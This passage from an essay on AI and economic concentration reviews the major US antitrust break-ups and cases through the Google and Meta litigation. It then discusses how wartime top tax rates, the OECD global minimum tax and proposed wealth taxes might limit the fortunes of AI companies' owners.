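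At first the break-up changed little. The successor companies had the same owners, and most kept to their own regions. Rockefeller, who held about a quarter of the shares, grew richer as their price rose. Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about two thirds before the judgment, because new oil fields had brought in competitors such as Gulf and Texaco, so economists disagree about how much the judgment itself did to increase competition. The successors did gain some independence. Standard Oil of Indiana soon adopted a process for getting more gasoline from crude oil, which the old headquarters in New York had refused to fund. The order ended one firm's control of the industry, but the small group of owners kept all their wealth.

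AT&T owned a network that its competitors needed. A rival long-distance carrier such as MCI could build its own link between Chicago and St. Louis, but most of its customers' calls still had to begin and end on AT&T's local lines. The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974, arguing that the company used its local monopolies to hold back competitors in long-distance service and telephone equipment.

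Other parts of the government tried to stop the case. In 1981 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the Justice Department to drop it because the armed forces relied on a unified network. William Baxter, who ran the department's antitrust division, refused. That September the trial judge, Harold Greene, said the government's evidence showed AT&T had broken the law, which gave the company a strong reason to settle. The settlement of January 1982 required AT&T to give up its local companies and released it from a 1956 decree that had kept it out of the computer business. In January 1984 the local companies became seven independent regional firms.

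The AT&T break-up has a better record than Standard Oil's. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 percent to around half by the mid-1990s, and prices fell, partly because regulators lowered the fees that carriers paid for local connections. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that American patenting in telecommunications rose after the break-up, mainly because of companies outside the Bell System. But local service remained a monopoly in most places for years, and mergers later reunited most of the regional firms in two companies.

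### Microsoft

Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers when the Justice Department and 20 states sued in May 1998. Netscape's web browser and the Java programming language threatened that position because they let developers write programs that could run on any operating system. If enough developers did so, customers would no longer need Windows. The government showed that Microsoft had used restrictive contracts with computer makers and internet providers to keep Netscape from reaching users.

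In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. A year later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the break-up. Jackson had held no proper hearing on the remedy and had given secret interviews to reporters. The appeals judges also said a court should order a break-up only with clearer evidence than usual that the illegal conduct preserved the monopoly. George W. Bush had become president by then, and his Justice Department settled the case. A decree of November 2002 made Microsoft disclose technical information to competitors and stop punishing computer makers that promoted their software.

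The decree came too late for Netscape, since Microsoft's browser had already taken almost the whole market. Windows kept its share of personal computers for another decade, and the serious challenge came from web services and smartphones. Some economists believe the case made Microsoft too cautious to crush the young Google, which is plausible but hard to test.

### Google

The government's case against Google, filed in October 2020, closely follows the Microsoft theory. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Google handled 80 percent of American search queries in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020. By 2021 it was paying browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion a year to be the exclusive default search engine. About half of all American queries passed through those defaults,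 which users rarely change. Because queries show which results people find useful, the contracts also gave Google data for improving its results. This attracted more users and brought in more advertising money to pay for the next contracts.

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the contracts were illegal, and the government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies. About 20 percent of American searches go through Chrome, but Google had not used its ownership of the browser to impose the illegal contracts. The evidence also showed that good engineering and a strong brand had helped Google keep its dominance, so he could not attribute enough of it to the contracts to justify a sale. Chrome relies on Google's technical systems and might work badly without them, and over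 80 percent of its users live outside the United States. The government's own expert expected a sale to move only about 7 percent of the market to rivals.

Mehta wrote that AI had "changed the course of this case". He let Google keep Chrome for the reasons above, though MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported that generative AI was the key factor. AI mattered more to his decision on whether to ban Google from paying for default placement at all. At the first trial, no witness had described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing in 2025, investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies, and Mehta thought these companies could compete with Google for placement better than any search company had in decades. He also worried that a ban would hurt the companies Google pays, such as Apple, which received about 20 billion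 dollars in 2022, while Google might keep most of its users and save the money. He left the payments in place but said he would reconsider if competition did not recover.

AI also led Mehta to widen the remedies. He barred exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini app as well as for search, and he made AI companies eligible for the data and search results that Google must supply to qualified competitors. It is uncertain how much this will help them. He cited research estimating that Google's data would raise the share of searches on Microsoft's Bing that lead to a click from 23.5 to 24.8 percent and shift only about 1 percent of the market. That research covered only desktop computers, where Bing is strongest, so the data might do more for competition on phones.

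The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026 and last six years, but by May Google had not shared any data. *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (MacRumors, 2026) explains that a five-member technical committee still had to settle licence terms, privacy safeguards and eligibility criteria. In November, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reported the committee's view that Google could supply search results to AI companies while blocking "grounding", in which a model bases its answers on those results.

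Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole judgment, or at least to keep companies like OpenAI from receiving its data. The government no longer asks for the sale of Chrome, only for a ban on Google paying to be the default. It argues that Mehta should first have asked whether competition could recover without the ban, and should have weighed the harm to other businesses only when choosing among remedies that would work. The states warn that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the court would hear the appeals in January 2027.

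Even after a final order, a company can follow the order's wording while defeating its purpose. In 2021 a judge in a suit by the games company Epic ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged up to 27 percent on the resulting purchases. According to The News International's *Apple vs Epic*, the judge did not find Apple in contempt until April 2025, and the Supreme Court will decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the spirit of an order that did not explicitly ban what it did.

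### Why the government lost to Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, sued Meta in December 2020. It accused the company of protecting a monopoly by buying two likely rivals, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had allowed the Instagram purchase at the time, as the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group on Meta's side, stresses in *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026).

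In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's antitrust case. The FTC had argued that Facebook and Instagram compete only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, because people use these apps to keep up with friends. Boasberg's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) found that Americans now spend only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They mostly watch short videos from strangers, much as they do on TikTok and YouTube. Including those two apps in the market can change the outcome of the case because it lowers Meta's share. For example, if people spent 80 hours on Meta's apps and 20 on Snapchat and MeWe, Meta's share would be 80 percent, but another 100 hours on TikTok and YouTube would reduce it to 40 percent. Meta's actual share of the time spent on all these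 apps is below 50 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*.

Timing also mattered in the case. According to Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), Boasberg held that the FTC could stop only conduct that breaks the law now or is about to. Whether Meta had a monopoly when it bought Instagram was therefore irrelevant. Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026) reports the FTC's reply that Boasberg should have looked at the market as it was when the suit began. If his reading stands, a company in a fast-changing market will have more to gain from delaying a case.

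### What antitrust law can do about AI companies

A firm that wins by making a better product does not break American antitrust law, however large its lead. Suppose an AI laboratory's models began to improve their own successors, and within a year 90 percent of business customers had switched to them because nothing else worked as well. The laboratory would have monopoly power, but a court would have no illegal act to punish or undo. Google's lawyers rely on this principle when they argue that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. European law also forbids a dominant firm to charge unfair prices, but it does not forbid dominance itself.

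The laboratory could be sued if it protected its lead by shutting others out, for example by paying cloud companies not to serve its rivals. Nvidia's large share of the AI chip market is likewise lawful, but threatening to delay deliveries to customers who also bought another company's chips might not be. Antitrust laws also do little to stop the other possible winners, because they do not limit how much one family may own across many competing firms or restrain a government that builds its own AI.

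Partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies are harder to classify. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and both developers buy computing from their investors. In January 2025 FTC staff reported that such deals could make it costly for developers to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about their competitors. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In March 2025, after a 15-month inquiry, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. In INET's *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek had urged authorities to examine such partnerships even when they fall short of the usual merger thresholds.

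The European Commission opened two formal investigations of AI-related conduct in December 2025. One concerns Google's use of web publishers' content and YouTube videos for its AI services, and the other concerns Meta's decision to bar rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp. Existing law can handle the question in both cases, which is whether a company is using its strength in an older market to win the new one.

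### Five years in court

The four American cases took six years on average to get from complaint to remedy.

| Case | Complaint | Remedy took effect | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | December 1911 | 5.1 |
| AT&T | November 1974 | January 1984 | 9.1 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | November 2002 | 4.5 |
| Google search | October 2020 | February 2026 | 5.3 |

The Google suit began two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the lead in AI kept changing hands as often as it has since 2023, it would do so about 20 times during a case of that length. As long as leads are that short, slow courts do little harm, because competitors will overtake the leader before a judge rules. The delay matters if a firm gains a lead quickly and keeps it. A firm whose AI research had become self-sustaining could be too far ahead for competitors to catch years before a court ordered a remedy,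 and the remedy would have to work against a much stronger company than the one the government had sued.

Merger control is faster because the authorities can act before a deal closes. In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, regulators in Europe also had objections, and Nvidia gave up in February 2022. But a company can get much of what it wants without a merger. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up that makes AI chips, and hired its founder and other senior staff. Authorities can still review such deals as mergers. The British authority did so in 2024 after Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection, although it cleared the deal.

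Authorities can also issue temporary orders while they investigate. Meta announced its new WhatsApp rules in October 2025, and Italy's competition authority ordered it to suspend them in December, before they had taken full effect. If the authority had waited for a final judgment, rival chatbots could have been off WhatsApp for years. But an authority needs strong early evidence to issue a temporary order, and it may turn out to have been wrong.

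The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further by setting rules in advance for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. A company normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU and a market value of 75 billion euros. It then has duties such as letting users remove pre-installed apps and giving rival search engines access to search data on fair terms. The Commission does not have to prove the company harmed competition. It proposed the law in December 2020, two months after the American suit against Google, and gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024, almost two years before the American remedies took effect.

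Because these duties apply however a company became large, they are more useful than Section 2 against a firm that won honestly with a better product. But regulators still have to enforce them. The first fines, in April 2025, were 500 million euros for Apple and 200 million for Meta. Apple's was less than 0.2 percent of its annual sales, far below the legal maximum of 10 percent.

The law's list of services predates ChatGPT and does not include AI models, so the Commission has to regulate them through its rules for search, operating systems and cloud computing. In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, and in January 2026 it began specifying what search data Google must give to chatbot providers. Under a similar system in Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority took nine months to place Google's search business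 under special rules. Its October 2025 decision covered the AI answers in search results but not the Gemini assistant.

### Foreign rivals and racing

Companies facing a break-up often say that it would help a foreign rival. The notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, brought to a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up American technology companies would strengthen Chinese ones. The AT&T break-up, which Weinberger had warned about, is the best historical test of this argument, and the results were mixed. The American telephone network did not collapse, and patenting rose. But AT&T's equipment business, which became Lucent in 1996, later merged with a French competitor, and the United States now depends largely on European companies for mobile network equipment. Bad investments during the internet boom harmed Lucent at least as much as the break-up did.

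The damage from breaking up an AI company would depend on what the court divided. Korinek reports that the compute in frontier models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that lost half its compute would fall about six months behind (ln 2 / ln 4.1 ≈ 0.49 years), almost as long as the average American lead over China. Forcing a cloud company to sell its stake in an AI laboratory would do much less damage, since the data centres would keep running and the laboratory could still rent them. The AT&T settlement similarly separated different businesses and left each one whole.

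More competitors could also make a dangerous race harder to stop. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back when a system looks unsafe, two developers will both hold back 81 percent of the time, but six will all hold back only 53 percent of the time. In practice, developers watch one another, so their choices are not independent. A single dominant firm might also be reckless even without competition. Still, a policy that adds competitors makes it harder for them to reach an agreement.

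Antitrust law is also an obstacle to such an agreement. An American engineers' society once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 and said that anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous for an industry should take the argument to Congress. AI developers that privately agreed to pause training could face the same objection under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The Justice Department can send companies a letter in advance saying that it does not plan to sue them, but the letter does not prevent private lawsuits. Developers would face less legal risk if Congress passed an exemption or the government ordered the pause itself.

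## Wartime taxes on the rich and the global minimum tax

Taxes can shrink the fortunes of a company's owners, whereas breaking up the company under antitrust law leaves those fortunes intact, as it did Rockefeller's. Many governments taxed the rich heavily for several decades of the twentieth century, starting in the two world wars. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax for multinational companies, meant to stop countries from undercutting one another's tax rates. A tax that kept a few owners of AI from becoming permanently far richer than everyone else would need the public support that the wartime taxes had and the international reach of the minimum tax.

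### Top tax rates in the world wars

The political scientist Kenneth Scheve said in Stanford News Service's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* that before 1914, top income tax rates never passed 10 percent and inheritance tax rates never passed 15 percent. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and supporters of the tax needed 18 years to overcome the ruling by amending the Constitution. The top rate was 7 percent when the new tax was introduced in 1913 and had risen to 77 percent by 1918.

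| Year | Top US income tax rate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 7% | First year of the modern income tax |
| 1918 | 77% | First World War |
| 1925 | 25% | Postwar tax cuts |
| 1932 | 63% | Great Depression |
| 1936 | 79% | New Deal |
| 1944 | 94% | Second World War |
| 1963 | 91% | Last year before the cuts of the 1960s |
| 1988 | 28% | After the tax reform of 1986 |
| 2026 | 37% | Current law |

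A top rate applies only to income above a threshold, which in 1918 was $1 million, so most rich people paid a smaller share of their income than the top rate. According to Common Dreams (2018), an American who made $300,000 paid less than $30,000 in federal income tax for 1916 and almost $93,000 under 1917 rates. The 1917 tax was about 31 percent of that income, though the top rate was 67 percent. Campaigners for the "conscription of wealth" wanted the same person to pay $200,000.

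To find out why countries had taxed the rich, Scheve and Stasavage (2015), in *Taxing the Rich*, collected top income tax rates in 20 countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America, from 1800 to 2013. They divided the record into five-year periods and estimated how the top rate changed after a country mobilised for a mass war, gave all men the vote or elected a government of the left. One version of their model, slightly simplified, is:

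top rate now = *ρ* × top rate five years earlier + *β*₁ × universal male suffrage + *β*₂ × war mobilisation + other factors

The other factors include a separate term for each period, so a drift toward higher taxes in all countries would not count as an effect of war. Scheve and Stasavage estimated *β*₂ at about 15 percentage points and *ρ* at 0.79, which means that a country that mobilised had a top rate about 15 points higher in the next period. About 12 points of that increase remained five years later, and about half remained after 15 years. In a second version, which compares each country with its own long-run average, the estimated war effect was about 17 points.

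The estimated effect of giving all men the vote on the top rate was minus 2 points in the first version and close to zero in the second, although the second estimate is so imprecise that it would also fit an effect of 12 points in either direction. Countries where the richest had taken a larger share of income did not go on to tax them more, but countries with high top rates later became more equal.

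Democracy still mattered in wartime. In the second version of the model, mobilisation raised the top rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by only about 1 point elsewhere, compared with about 16 and 11 points in the first version. Voters had outnumbered the rich for decades without taxing them heavily, but the war apparently gave them an argument for doing so that politicians found hard to reject.

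### The conscription of wealth

Scheve and Stasavage, in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, think the argument for taxing the rich in wartime was about fairness. In peacetime, supporters of progressive taxes say that the rich can more easily afford to pay, and opponents reply that the state should treat everybody alike and charge one rate. Neither side persuades the other. A compensatory argument instead holds that the state has already treated people unequally and that taxing the rich would make up for it. This was easy to believe during the world wars, because governments conscripted men to fight but did not conscript capital, and its owners profited from wartime demand.

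In April 1917 Canada's finance minister rejected an income tax. In May the government announced conscription, and unions and left-wing parties demanded that it conscript wealth as well. The government introduced an income tax in July. By the election that autumn, the opposition Liberals were objecting that the government conscripted "human life only", and the governing side was promising to conscript wealth through taxes on income and war profits. Because a parliamentary majority was enough to pass the tax, nothing delayed it once the government changed its mind.

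Scheve and Stasavage also considered other explanations for the wartime taxes on the rich. Governments raised taxes proportionally more on the rich than on everyone else, so the increases were not simply part of a general rise. In Britain, total taxes on an income of £50,000 rose from 8.4 percent in 1913 to 50.6 percent in 1918, while those on an income of £100 rose from 5.4 to 9.9 percent. A lack of other sources of money does not explain the taxes either, since the most financially desperate countries were not the ones that imposed them. Britain and the United States lost relatively little property but responded as strongly as France did, which suggests that the taxes did not depend on wartime destruction weakening the rich politically.

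A reviewer in the Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich* accepted the link between mobilisation and top tax rates but thought that only two pieces of evidence supported the fairness explanation. As part of their evidence, the researchers classified the main argument of every British parliamentary speech on the income tax from 1909 and from 1914 to 1918. But politicians may decide on a tax for other reasons and then use whatever argument sounds best, so the speeches are better evidence of what voters would accept than of why governments acted.

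Dorr and Shin (2020) give more weight to power in *War, inequality, and taxation*, a study of up to 18 countries. They argued that war sets off a conflict between classes. The poor want the rich to pay in return for conscription, while the rich want lower taxes because they expect to lose wealth in the war. Dorr and Shin concluded that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. If so, a fair argument for taxing the rich is not enough, and it matters whether voters make it before or after AI has enriched the people who would pay.

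Neither explanation makes a repeat seem likely. Scheve and Stasavage don't expect the conditions that led to the high rates to return, because precision weapons and drones have made mass armies unnecessary. Military AI would further reduce the need for soldiers. A government that needs fewer people to fight or work asks less of its citizens, so it has less to compensate them for.

Compensatory arguments can also apply outside war. New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* reports Scheve and Stasavage's prediction that taxes on the rich will rise only if supporters of those taxes find new arguments of this kind. Governments might create grounds for such arguments by giving AI companies subsidies, public land or the right to train on other people's work without payment. The 2008 financial crisis suggests that these favours have a weaker effect than conscription. Governments rescued banks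 at public expense, a plain case of unequal treatment, but the top American income tax rate rose only from 35 to 39.6 percent, in 2013. Britain's rose from 40 to 50 percent in 2010 and fell to 45 percent three years later. Voters could also ask their government to withdraw a subsidy instead of taxing its recipients, which Scheve and Stasavage call the most direct route to fairness.

### Whether it takes violence

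The historian Walter Scheidel makes a much stronger claim than Scheve and Stasavage. *The Great Leveler* (2017) argues that, since the Stone Age, only four kinds of disaster have greatly reduced inequality: mass warfare, violent revolution, state collapse and deadly epidemics. Peaceful reforms, he says, have at most slowed the growth of inequality or reduced it a little. He accepts that the future may differ from the past, but if the pattern holds, elections and negotiations alone will not stop a small class of owners from growing far richer than everyone else.

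Peacetime reforms count against Scheidel more than against Scheve and Stasavage. Scheve and Stasavage's average war effect of 15 points is compatible with large tax increases in peacetime, whereas a few good counterexamples could refute Scheidel's claim that only violence levels societies. The best American counterexample is the peacetime rise in the top rate from 25 percent to 63 percent in 1932 and 79 percent in 1936. The Depression was a disaster too, but not one of the four kinds of disaster in Scheidel's account. Britain's government had proposed heavier taxes on the rich in its 1909 budget, also in peacetime. The House of Lords, whose members included many of the people who would pay them, rejected the budget. The government needed one election to pass it and another before Parliament limited the Lords' veto in 1911. The resulting top rate was still only about 8 percent.

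Scheidel's defenders can reply that high tax rates are not the same as lower inequality, and that the largest falls in inequality did follow the wars. In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), the Swedish economist Daniel Waldenström instead attributes most of the twentieth-century decline in wealth concentration to ordinary households buying homes and saving for retirement. Wealth concentration also fell in Sweden, which stayed out of both wars. If he is right, it can fall without a war, but this may be harder in a heavily automated economy, because most of those households paid for their homes and pensions out of wages.

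Researchers also disagree about how long the wartime taxes lasted. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) reproduces the abstract of a separate study by Juliana Londoño Vélez, who defined mass mobilisation as more than 2 percent of the population serving in the military. She too found that war, not democracy, made taxes more progressive, and that the effect outlasted the war. Scheve and Stasavage agree that it outlasted the wars but stress that it was temporary. In their 20 countries, average government revenue rose from 20 percent of national output in 1950 to 43 percent by the end of the century, while top tax rates fell. A tax on AI's owners would have to last longer than the wartime taxes did if automation kept widening the gap between those owners and everyone else.

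### How the global minimum tax works

A majority in one country can raise taxes on capital, but its government has to worry that companies will leave for other countries. *The Mirage of Mobile Capital* describes the usual fear that a high tax will drive investment away, the country will lower its rate to attract it back, and similar countries will then do the same. This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which countries cut taxes instead of racing.

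Governments tried to change the payoffs with the 2021 agreement. They negotiated it through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, in a wider group called the Inclusive Framework. The agreement sets a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of multinationals with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros. The minimum applies separately in each country where a company operates, so a company's high taxes in Germany do not make up for low ones in Bermuda.

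Suppose a French company reports 100 million euros of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. Three governments, or groups of governments, can collect the missing 10 million:

- The low-tax country itself has the first claim, and can charge a domestic top-up tax.
- If it does not, France can charge the parent company.
- If France does not either, other countries where the company operates can divide the 10 million among themselves, according to how many of its employees and physical assets each one has.

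The company pays 15 million in every case, so a low rate no longer attracts it, and a government that keeps its rate low gives 10 million a year to other governments. This works as long as those other governments want the money, and nobody has to punish the low-tax country or persuade it to sign anything. Companies file returns showing their profit and tax in each country, which ordinary tax inspectors can check.

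The agreement came after a decade of negotiations, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Ireland, which had built much of its economy on a 12.5 percent corporate tax rate, joined only in the last days. European Union tax laws need the consent of every member, so Poland and then Hungary were able to delay the EU's version during 2022. Hungary agreed that December in a deal that also covered EU money it was waiting for. The first taxes took effect in 2024, when the OECD estimated that the system would raise between 155 and 192 billion dollars a year.

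The tax has a gap that matters for AI. Companies can exclude profit equal to a percentage of their payroll and of the value of their tangible assets, such as buildings and machines. The percentage for assets started at 8 percent and falls in steps to 5 percent. A data centre worth 10 billion dollars will then exempt 500 million dollars of profit a year. If it earns 1 billion, half its profit is exempt from the minimum, and a country can offer it an overall rate of only 7.5 percent. The exclusion is meant to spare real investment while taxing profits that are in a country only on paper. But countries compete for real investment, including Microsoft's data centres, as Kern observes in *The Hole in the Global Minimum Tax*. If robots and chips did most of the work, the exclusion would cover much more of the economy.

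### The American exemption

Joining the global minimum tax was the better fiscal choice for the United States whatever other governments did, which is the reverse of a prisoner's dilemma. An analysis in Tax Notes cites estimates that the United States would lose 56 billion dollars over ten years if it joined along with the rest of the world. Congress's tax staff put the loss at 122 billion if the others went ahead without it. If the United States joined and no more countries did, it would gain 236 billion.

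Congress never passed the necessary law. President Joe Biden's administration had helped negotiate the agreement but could not get the tax through the Senate in 2022. Olson's account of concentrated interests fits well here, because a few hundred companies would have paid the tax and the extra revenue would have gone to the public at large. There were also objections of principle. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *US Following Pillar Two Would Undermine Congress’ Rightful Power* complained that Pakistan could tax an American company's profits in India if India taxed them too lightly, and warned that presidents could use the agreement to get around Congress when it refused to raise taxes. The system is meant to allow the kind of tax described in the first objection. Its critics and designers disagree about whether a government may tax a company's profits from another country.

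On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump declared that the agreement, which had taken ten years to reach, had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then proposed what Clausing (2026) calls a "revenge tax" on foreign investors whose governments used certain taxes against American companies. It would have raised those investors' tax rates by 5 percentage points a year, up to a total of 20 points. The House of Representatives passed it in May as part of a larger bill. Under this threat, the other large rich economies in the Group of Seven (G7) agreed in principle in June to exempt American multinationals, and Congress dropped the tax.

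The whole Inclusive Framework, by then almost 150 countries, approved the details in January 2026. Under the "side-by-side" arrangement, other governments may no longer use the second and third steps described above to collect missing tax from multinationals with American parents. The domestic top-up still applies to them, so Ireland can continue to tax Apple's Irish profits at 15 percent. The official reason for the exemption is that the United States already has its own minimum taxes. But its tax on foreign profits depends on a company's average tax rate across countries. A company that earns half its foreign profits in a country taxing at 30 percent and half in a country taxing at zero pays an average of 15 percent, so it owes the United States nothing extra. The global rules would have charged it 15 percent on the untaxed half.

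In the Taipei Times, critics called the deal a "free pass" for large American companies and blamed power imbalances that had compromised the OECD process from the start. The exemption also restores some of the incentive for countries to undercut each other's tax rates. If a low-tax country now abolishes its domestic top-up, no other country can charge American companies the difference. Suppose a country hosts 100 billion dollars of multinational profit, 80 billion of it American, and cuts its rate from 15 to 5 percent. Its revenue from the non-American companies drops from 3 billion to 1 billion. To collect as much in total as before, it would need three and a half times as much American profit. Established low-tax countries therefore have reason to keep the minimum for now. A small country that hosts few multinationals has much less to lose by undercutting those countries.

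The agreement has survived in this weaker form. The research group ITEP counts 65 countries that are implementing the minimum tax, including most major economies, and the Inclusive Framework plans to review by 2029 whether the side-by-side arrangement has distorted competition. The mechanism worked well against small countries that wanted to tax companies below the minimum. It failed against the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, because the United States was the only participant that could threaten to make collecting the tax cost more than it raised.

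### A global tax on capital

Piketty proposed a progressive tax on wealth in every country at once. In *Piketty in America*, Bankman and Shaviro (2015) quote his admission that it would need "a very high and no doubt unrealistic level of international cooperation". He hoped governments could approach it in stages, beginning with a continent or region. Bankman and Shaviro add that American courts might hold a federal wealth tax unconstitutional, even if Congress passed it. The Supreme Court avoided deciding the question in a 2024 case.

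Trammell and Patel think the tax will become both more necessary and harder to enforce, because automation will make capital more mobile. A factory can't leave a country that raises its taxes, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere. How fast capital shifts to low-tax countries this way depends on the rate of return. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and reinvests all the earnings in the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 percent a year, that country holds twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years. At 100 percent, this takes about seven months.

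Machines that wear out quickly are easier to relocate in this way. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30 percent of their value a year, compared with 5 to 10 percent for capital in the past. If an owner stops replacing these chips, less than half their value remains after two years. If a government raised its tax on data centres, most of the value it meant to tax might therefore be gone by the next election.

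Capital today also has to stay near people who can put it to use. A chip designer needs engineers, and most small tax havens have few. Fully automated factories could move to almost empty countries, or eventually to international waters and outer space, where no government has jurisdiction. Trammell and Patel would tax land and minerals more heavily because these cannot be moved. But nobody would want to own a field if the yearly tax exceeded the rent. Such taxes can therefore raise no more than natural resources earn, which for now is a small share of total income.

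Some evidence suggests that this fear is exaggerated for taxes on people. Scheve and Stasavage found no link between restrictions on moving capital abroad and the top rate of personal income tax, though other researchers have found one for corporate taxes. A government can tax owners wherever their machines are, and the United States already taxes its citizens' worldwide income even if they live abroad. Trammell and Patel themselves say people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. The harder problem with such a tax is finding out what the owners have.

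Governments have solved that problem before by using their market power. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on all payments from the United States unless they reported their American account holders. Trammell and Patel credit the law with making Switzerland give up its banking secrecy.

The same method suggests a reply to their pessimism. If the United States and China both wanted a minimum tax on capital, they could probably impose one on most smaller states. Together they produce over 40 percent of world output, and a tax haven full of automated factories would still have to buy chips and machines and sell what it made. The two countries could refuse to supply it long before it grew large enough to threaten them. Olson also expected groups this small to reach a bargain.

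Much depends on whether both countries want it. Either might prefer to be the haven itself, because attracting the other's capital would strengthen its economy and its army. In 2025 the United States used its market power to weaken a minimum tax. Stiglitz and Ghosh argue in *The US Threat to Progress on Tax Multilateralism* that such power has limits, because the more a country's companies depend on a partner, the harder it is to coerce that partner without hurting those companies. Their example is China's threat to restrict exports of rare earths. Some smaller states have similar leverage over the AI industry. Taiwan has chip factories, and the Netherlands has ASML, the company that makes the machines that print advanced chips.

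Governments could also raise the OECD minimum tax for the most profitable companies. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes this in case AI moves income from wages to profits and concentrates those profits in a few firms. ITEP argues that a stronger corporate tax would be harder for opponents to block or undo than a wealth tax, and would reach most of the income of the richest Americans before they receive it. But a tax on profits collects little from a company that reinvests everything and reports small profits while its value soars, as several AI developers do.

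Patel has the opposite worry, that a wealth tax would come to take too much. On his podcast, he said that a rate of 0.5 percent might not stay there, since the income tax began low and rose until the top American rate was around 40 percent, and that investors who expected this would invest less. The history of the top rate only partly supports him. It jumped during two wars and a depression rather than rising gradually, and it is now less than half what it was in 1944. Trammell replied that the choice of tax is separate from what the government does with the money, and suggested a broad tax whose proceeds would buy shares for everyone.

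### A minimum tax on billionaires

The closest thing to a global capital tax on any official agenda is a plan by the French economist Gabriel Zucman. In a June 2024 report for Brazil's G20 presidency, he proposed that the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. He estimated that they were paying about 0.3 percent. Someone worth 10 billion dollars who now pays 30 million would owe another 170 million. He expected the tax to raise between 200 and 250 billion dollars a year.

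Zucman's plan follows the logic of the corporate minimum tax. Countries can choose which tax to use, and not all of them have to join. If a billionaire moved to a country with lower taxes, the old country could keep collecting the difference for some years. This makes the plan easier to start than Piketty's, but its rate suits today's returns. A 2 percent tax on a fortune takes 40 percent of its annual earnings if the return is 5 percent, but less than 7 percent if the return is 30 percent. In the fast-growing economy that Trammell and Patel describe, the tax would hardly slow the growth of the largest fortunes.

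The G20's finance ministers agreed in July 2024 to cooperate on taxing the very rich effectively, while respecting each country's sovereignty over its taxes. They set no rate or date. Janet Yellen, then the American Treasury secretary, said she saw no need for a global agreement, so American reluctance predates Trump's second term. South Africa kept the subject on the agenda during its presidency in 2025. The United States, which took over for 2026, chose to focus on deregulation, energy and new technology.

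France came closest to acting alone. In February 2025 its National Assembly voted for a 2 percent minimum tax on fortunes above 100 million euros. The Senate rejected the bill in June, and in October the Assembly voted against the tax when it came back as part of the budget. Opponents warned that entrepreneurs would leave, and that founders of companies such as the AI developer Mistral would owe tax on shares they could not easily sell.

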